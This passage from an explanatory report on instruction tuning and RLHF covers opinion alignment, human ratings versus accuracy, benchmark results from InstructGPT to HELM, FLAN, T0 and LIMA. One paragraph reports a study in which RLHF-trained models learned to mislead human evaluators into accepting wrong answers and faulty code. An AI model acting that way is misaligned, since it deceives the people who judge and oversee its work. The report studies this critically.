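where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group chooses "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always chooses the next option. Then $W$ is 1 and the score is about 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

The table gives average scores for the base GPT-3 model (davinci on the API) and text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

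| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched each of these groups less well than the base model did, but the drop was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. The match worsened partly because text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, such as approval of Joe Biden. A model that always gives the same answer cannot match a group whose members disagree, even if it picks the group's most common view.

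Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled the labelers in the InstructGPT survey, particularly in education. But they warned against concluding that the labelers had passed on their opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed who produced the data for its commercial models. There are other reasons for doubt. The Pew surveys cover only Americans, and most labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were not American. A model that AI21 Labs had tuned on human feedback stayed close to the base models. People aged 65 and over were a poor match for all nine models, including those tuned without human feedback, so the lack of older labelers cannot fully explain the mismatch.

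Reward models from outside OpenAI show a different pattern. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to survey questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. These results are not directly comparable with those of Santurkar and colleagues, who measured finished language models. Still, the difference makes it doubtful that human feedback pushes opinions in the same direction regardless of who collects it.

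When Santurkar and colleagues wrote a group's identity into the prompt, the match usually improved a little, but neither problem went away and the gaps between groups remained. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether such leanings appear in ordinary commercial writing.

### Style and accuracy

People can also prefer a model's answers even when the model has become no more accurate. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller base models on ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

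Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open base model, answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before this training and 15% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

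The crowd workers were partly right, because the imitation models had become much better at following instructions. But their ratings also reflected an impression that the models were more accurate than they were. OpenAI's labelers had more training and closer supervision, but they too could judge whether an answer attempted the task more easily than whether an unfamiliar fact was true.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it trains a model directly for approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. The training raised people's approval of the outputs without necessarily making the outputs more correct, and people made more errors when evaluating them. In question answering, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with full confidence. In programming, they mainly accepted more incorrect programs with 75%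 confidence. This is more direct evidence about RLHF than the imitation study, although the tasks were narrower than the mix OpenAI's customers sent.

Users may also fail to notice flaws in safety advice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' and participants' ratings of advice about abuse through technology. Participants rated how confident they felt about following the advice and how difficult it would be. These ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and those they had judged imperfect. Advice can be easy to follow but incomplete, so users' confidence is a poor substitute for expert review.

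People's stated priorities don't fully explain how they rate AI answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said what mattered to them in an answer, then rated 29,347 answers to their own prompts. On average, they scored the importance of factual accuracy at 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings were associated at least as closely with length, formatting and the wording of refusals as with text-based measures of the qualities they had named. Those measures were crude, which may explain part of the gap. People who cared most about a quality did tend to favour models that other participants considered strong in it.

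Reward models can inherit this reliance on visible features. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative and persuasive texts matched for length, grammar and factual accuracy. Standard reward models, which output a single score as OpenAI's did, picked the text people preferred 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. These choices were subtler than most of those OpenAI's labelers faced, but 46% of customers' prompts were for text generation, where choosing between competent drafts often comes down to taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can also add biases, favouring vague or jargon-filled answers more than people did.

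Citations are a good test of whether people look beyond appearances, because a reader can follow them. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from raters who, unlike OpenAI's labelers, were users comparing two AI search systems' answers to their own questions. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were linked to winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the accompanying claim, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. The analysis is correlational, and the part on whether citations supported their claims covered only about 800 conversations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant link between votes and the quality of the news sources an answer cited.

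Other studies found that readers judged citations more carefully. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and rated answers lower when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Raters in these scientific settings may have had more reason to check the sources, or been better at checking them. A company that relies on human ratings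 to choose a model would therefore be wise to use raters who know the subject and have time to check the answers.

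## Benchmark results from OpenAI and from outsiders

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, usually with known answers, and they can reveal errors that a rater might miss in a fluent answer. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on benchmarks for truthfulness, toxic language and social bias, and on ordinary language tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. InstructGPT's results were much more mixed than its human ratings, and it did worse than GPT-3 on several tasks. Academic researchers later tested OpenAI's commercial models, but by then OpenAI had changed both the training method and the base model, so it is hard to tell what instruction tuning contributed.

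### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created it, found in 2021 that the best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers reasoned that this would happen if models learn falsehoods from the web, since a larger model imitates its training text more closely. They thought that fine-tuning on an objective other than imitation was more promising than making models larger, and InstructGPT was an early test of that idea.

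The main TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative, because a model could score perfectly on truth alone by always replying "I have no comment". Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their preprint that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, where they reported human evaluations, they called the improvements "small but significant".

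The larger claim probably came from automatic scoring, which put the biggest InstructGPT at 69% and the biggest GPT-3 at 25%. The scorer was a version of GPT-3 that TruthfulQA's creators had fine-tuned on human judgements. Evans, Lin and Hilton reported in a 2022 post that the scorer predicted human truthfulness ratings with about 90% accuracy for earlier families of models but seemed to overrate InstructGPT, which wrote long answers full of caveats. Caveats had tended to accompany true answers in the scorer's training data, and a long answer usually mentions something concrete about the question, even if it asserts nothing.

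Some of the caveats were false. InstructGPT often wrote that it was difficult to say whether something was true because it depended on several factors. It hedged in the same way when asked about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Evans and colleagues counted such an answer as false if those factors were not what made the question hard. In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "more often", and thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

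The larger models still showed a real improvement. TruthfulQA used GPT-3 to help select its questions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but InstructGPT's lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller on questions chosen without GPT-3. InstructGPT also responded better when told to write "I have no comment" unless it was certain, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood. This could help a company that prefers no answer to a wrong one.

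The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception. It did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although labelers preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxic language, OpenAI gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and had them write the rest. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The researchers tried the openings with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The average scores for the largest models were:

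| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default. It became less toxic when asked to be respectful, while GPT-3's toxicity score hardly changed. It became much more toxic when asked to be offensive, since OpenAI had not trained it to refuse. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to instructions about tone, rather than more polite in general. This helps a company that writes the instructions itself, but much less if its users can write them.

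The absolute scores are higher than ordinary use would produce, because OpenAI deliberately included many toxic openings. Labelers who rated continuations of 1,729 openings found the same pattern for the first two conditions. They rated SFT, the model trained only on written answers, as the least toxic, but they also thought its continuations fitted the openings worst and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that SFT was writing very short or degenerate text, which would lower its toxicity score without making it more useful.

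For social bias, OpenAI used two benchmarks made of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. In one pair, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. The researchers calculated how the model divided its probability between the two sentences. If one gets a share $p$, the score is the entropy

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when the model has no preference and 0 when it is certain. A split of 92% to 8% gives about 0.40, and a split of 96% to 4% gives about 0.24.

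With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs and the largest InstructGPT 0.413, so the training had made almost no difference. When the models were asked to be respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.243 and GPT-3's to 0.362. A lower score indicates more bias, so by this measure the instruction made InstructGPT more biased.

Entropy is a crude measure of bias, though, because a model that always preferred the sentence that went against a stereotype would also score near zero. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which sentences the models favoured, and concluded that the instructed models were simply more certain of their choices. Santurkar and colleagues saw the same certainty in text-davinci-003's survey answers.

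### What the training cost on other tasks

OpenAI also found an alignment tax, meaning that training the model to behave as people wanted had made it worse at some other tasks. The researchers worried that a high tax would push customers towards models that were more capable but less well behaved. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
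|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The PPO model, fine-tuned without pretraining text, scored about a third lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, half as high on DROP and well over a third lower on translation. PPO-ptx, which added pretraining text during fine-tuning, recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Both models beat GPT-3 on RTE.

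InstructGPT's decline on DROP and SQuADv2 may come partly from how the benchmarks score answers. Both use F1, which measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in a reference answer. Instruction tuning encourages fuller answers, and the extra words can lower the score even when the answer is correct. For one question in DROP, the reference answer is "25 to 44". The answer "People aged 25 to 44" would score 0.75 because only three of its five words match.

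Most of InstructGPT's deficit disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, which show a model how short its answers should be. PPO-ptx scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, against 69.8 for GPT-3, and 33.3 on DROP, against 35.3. SFT scored slightly above GPT-3 on DROP with examples, though without them it had scored little more than half as high. These models had evidently kept most of the ability. More of the gap remained in translation, at 36.8 against 39.9. The PPO version also stayed far behind on SQuADv2, at 52.0, so answer format cannot fully explain its deficit there.

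### Why pretraining text helped

OpenAI first tested whether a larger KL penalty could stop the model from drifting, which would have made the pretraining text unnecessary. The researchers used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference point, and raised the penalty in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text with a weight of 20 or more restored the scores with only a small loss of reward.

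Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data was critical. The reason may be that the training objective applies the KL penalty only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. Nearly all of those prompts were in English, so a change that damaged the model's French would hardly affect the penalty, however large its weight. A larger weight would mainly limit changes to the model's answers to customers' prompts, which OpenAI wanted to change.

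Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. If an update makes the model worse at predicting French sentences or encyclopedia articles, the loss on those passages rises, and training corrects for it. The model can still change how it answers customers.

Mixing in pretraining text roughly doubled the training time. When the researchers used half as much of it, the model often got steadily worse at predicting such text during training. Using four times as much seemed to improve human ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times longer. The remedy also weakened with longer training. When OpenAI doubled the number of training episodes for the smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

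### The models that outsiders could test

Researchers outside OpenAI could test only the models it sold through its API. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, set out their lineage from OpenAI's documentation:

| Model | Made from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
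| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Ordinary text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce answers that labelers wrote and outputs from earlier models that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Unlike InstructGPT in the paper, it is not trained against a reward model. Some of the earlier models may have been trained with reinforcement learning, in which case FeedME would have passed on some of its effects.

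Many researchers assumed that text-davinci-002 was a product of RLHF until OpenAI published an index of its models late in 2022. The first model in this line that OpenAI trained with PPO was text-davinci-003, which it released on 28 November of that year, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

The change of base model matters even more, because comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 shows the combined effect of FeedME and a newer base model trained on code. Comparing text-davinci-001 with davinci, and text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002, isolates the effect of FeedME, but only approximately, because OpenAI did not publish the training data.

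### HELM

The largest outside comparison of the period was Stanford University's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022). It tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 main tasks, including question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 18% of these tasks, and often under different conditions. The HELM team gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples.

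text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with the others. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had no instruction tuning, came second. Anthropic's instruction-tuned model came third, with 52 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that instruction tuning and human feedback are an efficient way to improve accuracy.

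The size of text-davinci-002's lead varied widely. It came first on all nine question-answering tasks, but on one set of factual questions it scored 38.9% and the runner-up 38.5%. On TruthfulQA it scored 62%, while the next model, Anthropic's, scored about 36%. HELM used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the faulty automatic scorer did not affect these results. Earlier that year, Evans and colleagues had calculated that if InstructGPT's progress with size continued in a straight line, even a model with a billion times GPT-3's parameters would score only 48% on this version. The jump to 62% was large, even though they expected faster progress than that and HELM's worked examples may have helped.

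text-davinci-002 also had weak spots. In one classification task, which involved choosing studies for a systematic review, it was right 40.8% of the time, while several other models reached 97.5%. On BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, it was by far the most accurate model at 89.5%. But when the text did not contain enough information to settle the answer, its errors tended to follow common social prejudices. Only two other models showed this tendency, and they were the next most accurate.

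HELM's results are weaker evidence for instruction tuning than the ranking suggests. T0++, an instruction-tuned 11-billion-parameter version of T0, finished outside the top ten, as did OpenAI's smaller tuned models, but Liang and colleagues did not count T0++ as instruction-tuned. The ten most accurate models all had at least 50 billion parameters, so instruction tuning did not make up for a small base model on these tasks. T0++ might have done better without worked examples, since its makers designed it for use without them.

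The way HELM posed multiple-choice questions could also change the ranking. One method shows the model all the options together, and another has it rate each option separately. On a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, Anthropic's model scored 69.6% when the options were shown together, and OPT, an untuned model from Meta, scored 30.9%. With separate ratings, adjusted for how probable each option was on its own, Anthropic's model scored 55.8% and OPT scored 58.6%. The two models may have known about equally much, but Anthropic's was much better at choosing from options shown together. That is an advantage for a business, since people tend to present choices that way.

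Liang and colleagues ran code-davinci-002, the base model of text-davinci-002, on only a small part of HELM, so the benchmark could not show how much of text-davinci-002's overall accuracy came from its base model. On that part, code-davinci-002 usually did better. It solved 52.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while text-davinci-002 solved 35.0% and no other model passed 16%. On a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, code-davinci-002 scored 72.7%, text-davinci-002 scored 65.1%, and the best of the other text models scored 29.4%. Most of text-davinci-002's lead in reasoning therefore came from its base model, and FeedME appears to have reduced that ability somewhat.

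### Comparing the models step by step

Ye and colleagues tested all six models in the lineage on 21 language-understanding datasets. The first, davinci, did well on several datasets without worked examples when the task description ended with the word "Answer". When the researchers removed that word, they could extract an answer from a far smaller share of its outputs on most of the datasets they tried. davinci could do the task, but it needed a prompt whose natural continuation was an answer. This is good evidence for OpenAI's "unlocking" account of instruction tuning.

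The other five models could do most of the tasks. The table shows their scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1), finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Each cell gives the score without worked examples, then the score with three.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | CoNLL 2003 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 73.4 / 85.4 | 18.9 / 35.7 | 42.2 / 48.8 |
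| code-davinci-002 | 83.6 / 86.6 | 69.0 / 54.5 | 48.4 / 75.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 / 82.7 | 54.7 / 61.6 | 52.6 / 70.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 50.5 / 57.7 | 64.3 / 72.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.3 / 80.7 | 43.4 / 57.7 | 69.0 / 69.0 |

OpenAI used FeedME for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but text-davinci-001 scored 18.9 at finding names without examples, while text-davinci-002 scored 54.7. The most likely reason for the difference is text-davinci-002's new base model, although OpenAI may also have used better training data. text-davinci-001 was the weakest of the five models overall. Ye and colleagues also asked the models to label the parts of speech in newspaper text. Even with three examples, text-davinci-001 never produced output in the right format, while text-davinci-002 reached about 79% accuracy.

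Reinforcement learning made no consistent difference. text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse at classifying sentiment and matching sentences by meaning. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like but adds little to its understanding of a task. This holds on average, but some scores changed a lot in both directions. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored about 12 points lower than text-davinci-002 on SQuAD and about 12 points higher on MNLI. With three examples, it scored 7 points higher on SQuAD.

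Some of these changes come from the form of the answers. gpt-3.5-turbo tended to answer SQuAD questions in full sentences, which often contained the right answer but scored badly. Its score rose from 55.3 to 80.7 when the prompt showed that a few words were enough. Scores also varied with the prompt's wording. Ye and colleagues used three prompts for each dataset, and text-davinci-002's SQuAD score without examples had a standard deviation of 11 points across them. That is almost as large as the gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

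code-davinci-002 often did as well as text-davinci-002 or better, particularly with worked examples. Given three examples, it judged the sentiment of laptop reviews correctly 97% of the time, compared with 85% for text-davinci-002. To save money or time, the researchers tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset, and a score near 75% from such a sample is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The gap on laptop reviews is wider than sampling error is likely to explain, and HELM's larger gap in mathematics points in the same direction. text-davinci-002 did do better at matching sentences and at working out what a pronoun refers to.

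On tasks with short, fixed answers, a customer willing to write good prompts and supply examples could do at least as well with the base model. In these tests, instruction tuning helped by reducing that work. Benchmarks of this kind are a poor guide to performance on writing and brainstorming, which customers asked for more often.

### The alignment tax by 2026

OpenAI could measure the alignment tax in 2022 by comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, because nearly everything it did in between was meant to make the model follow instructions. Developers now also use the later stages of training to teach reasoning, coding and agent work, as Chang and colleagues did before their RLHF stage.

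A finished model can beat its base model on a mathematics benchmark even if RLHF made it somewhat worse at mathematics, because an earlier training stage added more than RLHF took away. To measure that loss, a developer has to test the model immediately before and after RLHF, on tasks that RLHF did not train. It also helps to run each test with and without worked examples, since InstructGPT's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP would otherwise have made it look much less capable than it was.

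## Training experiments on new tasks and small datasets

OpenAI's commercial models differed from one another in several ways, so researchers could not determine by testing them why training on some requests improves a model's answers to others. By training their own models, they can change one thing at a time. They can leave a type of task out of the training data and then test the model on it, or cut the data to a thousand examples and see how well the model follows instructions.

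### FLAN and the withheld tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 public datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. They named the result FLAN.

The FLAN researchers sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. To test FLAN on a cluster, they trained the model on the other clusters, then gave it the missing tasks with an instruction and no worked examples. When they tested natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another, they also left the paraphrase datasets out of training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. Each cluster they tested required its own training run, so FLAN is a set of models.

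For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten instruction templates. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. When a task had a fixed set of answers, the researchers listed them at the end of the prompt. Without the list, the model might have divided its probability among many ways of saying "yes", and "no" could have scored higher than any one of them.

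When neither model was given worked examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was somewhat larger. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. For these counts, the researchers used whichever template did best on a set of development examples, so they needed some labelled data. GPT-3 also came from a different pretraining run, so FLAN's own base model is the better comparison. Instruction tuning raised that model's scores on most datasets too.

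Instruction tuning did little for tasks that only required the model to finish a sentence, because a base model already does this and an instruction adds almost nothing. FLAN beat its base model on three of seven such tasks, which tested common sense or the meaning of pronouns.

To find the cause of the gains, Wei and colleagues then withheld inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions from training, and trained on one other cluster of tasks, then two, and so on up to seven. The average score on the withheld tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in a single fixed order, so the result doesn't show which ones helped most.

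"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested training without instructions. In one version, the model saw only inputs and outputs, for example "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." In another, the name of the dataset came first. Both versions did much worse than FLAN on new tasks. The model therefore needed practice at connecting written instructions with the right task, as well as practice at many tasks.

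On the withheld tasks, instruction tuning helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but hurt models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

### T0 and Flan-PaLM

Small models can benefit, however. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and called it T0. They trained a single model without four types of task, then tested it on those types. This is closer to the situation of a company that buys one model for jobs its maker did not foresee. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets tested, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved with this tuning.

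The T0 team offered two possible reasons for the disagreement with FLAN. T5 was first pretrained to fill in missing words, which they considered more effective than only predicting the next token. The T0 prompts were also more varied. The team had put out an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions responded. In one prompt, an administrator of the question site Quora wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged.

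Training T0 on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised its median score on 8 of the 11 withheld datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between prompt wordings on 7. Extra templates had made almost no difference to FLAN, perhaps because its templates were more alike.

GPT-3's sensitivity to prompt wording was a practical problem for its customers. On the inference dataset RTE, Sanh and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 58.8% with the prompt wording from OpenAI's paper. With nine other wordings, the median was about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A customer who used one of those nine might have concluded that GPT-3 could not do the task.

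Google took the approach much further in 2022 with Flan-PaLM. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), it covered 1,836 tasks and three model sizes, the largest with 540 billion parameters, and improved results by 9.4% on average. Google also added examples of written-out reasoning, so the average gain doesn't show how much the extra tasks contributed. *The Flan Collection* (2023) gives more direct evidence about the data. It describes a mixture of the popular public collections with new templates added. On two broad benchmarks outside the training data, models trained on this mixture beat those trained on the older collections, often by a wide margin.

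### Instructions that resemble customers' requests

For OpenAI's purposes, academic datasets were a poor substitute for customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0's. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to customers' prompts over the FLAN version's 78% of the time (±4 percentage points) and over the T0 version's 79% of the time (±4 points).

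The InstructGPT paper gives two explanations for why models trained on public datasets did worse on customers' requests. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, while customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming. Public datasets also lack the variety of real requests. FLAN, for example, took as many as 30,000 examples from each dataset and phrased them using the same ten templates.

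The 78% and 79% also include the effect of reinforcement learning, which the FLAN and T0 versions did not have. SFT is a fairer comparison because it was also trained without it. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons with SFT and the T0 version won 26.8%, so most of the gap remains without reinforcement learning. However, the judges came from the same team that had written SFT's training answers and may have favoured their own style. The ranking might also have been different on classification tasks. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most broadly capable model would train on both kinds of data.

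Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the value of variety more directly in *LIMA*, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on 2,000 filtered answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 articles from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. ChatGPT graded the models' helpfulness from 1 to 6 and gave the Stack Exchange version clearly higher marks. Quality also mattered, as a version trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point lower. But increasing the filtered data up to 16-fold made no difference.

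The two sites differ in more than variety, and another AI model did the grading. Still, the result agrees with the FLAN experiment, in which the extra data came from new kinds of task. Extra training data helps when it adds new kinds of request, but more requests of a familiar kind soon stop helping.

### LIMA's thousand examples

If a small, varied dataset is enough, the base model must already have most of the ability. OpenAI had suggested this when it wrote that its training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. Zhou and colleagues generalized this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

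"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a small dataset could teach a language model to respond like an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without human preference rankings or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an academic dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

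Crowd workers then compared the answers of this model, LIMA, with those of commercial products on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model that the researchers trained on 52,000 examples from another project.

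These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The result against text-davinci-003 doesn't show that reinforcement learning was useless, because the two models had different base models. Crowd workers can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy, as they did with models that imitated ChatGPT. LIMA's dataset had few examples, but the answers were long. They totaled about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than OpenAI's labelers wrote for InstructGPT.

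None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a follow-up question, yet the model could hold a conversation of sorts. The researchers rated 45% of its replies excellent, although in 6 of 10 conversations it failed within three exchanges. They then added 30 conversations to the data and retrained the model from the start. Excellent replies rose to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten test conversations is a small sample, but 30 examples seem far too few to teach a model how conversations work.

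Zhou and colleagues did not consider LIMA ready to sell. Writing good training examples took a lot of effort, and an unlucky random choice of tokens or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. LIMA also recommended a product to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog.

### Base models without further training

Under this hypothesis, a good enough prompt should turn a base model into an assistant without training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe one such prompt, called URIAL, which explains the task and then gives a few worked examples. They also cite Hewitt and colleagues (2024) as an example of adapting a model without changing its parameters. A model can thus follow instructions without having been trained on instruction data.

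Instruction following may be less stable in a base model than in a tuned one. In a reply to rpglover64's forum question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023), the user Jozdien showed base GPT-3 following an instruction after a very simple prompt. After a few lines, the output became repetitive and new questions appeared. This is only one forum example, but it matches OpenAI's moon-landing example.

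The T0 researchers had suggested that the ability comes from pretraining. Many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining already includes something very close to supervised training on question answering. Other common tasks presumably appear in the pretraining data in the same way.

Researchers have also compared the probabilities that base models and their tuned versions give to each token. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews this work and concludes that much of the difference is in a small set of stylistic tokens. Its own experiments suggest that reasoning ability may be less superficial than these differences in style.

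### Measuring how much the training adds

Mathematics is a difficult case for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems or 1,000 questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples gave far better results on those tasks.

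Learning an assistant's style is therefore not enough for a good score in mathematics. But a defender of the hypothesis could reply that 1,000 problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so training on them must also have drawn out something the model had already learned. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what counts as an ability, which the hypothesis doesn't clearly define.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the vague term with a quantity. They consider programs $P$ that can use a model with parameters $\theta$, and ask how short such a program can be if it has to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$:

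$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program contains whatever adapts the model, which could be a prompt, a small training set or a set of changes to the parameters. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the model must already have contained nearly everything the task requires. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. The length of each one is an upper limit on the minimum.

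They kept the programs short by using the model to compress the text in them. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability near 1 takes up almost no space, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes up about 10 bits.

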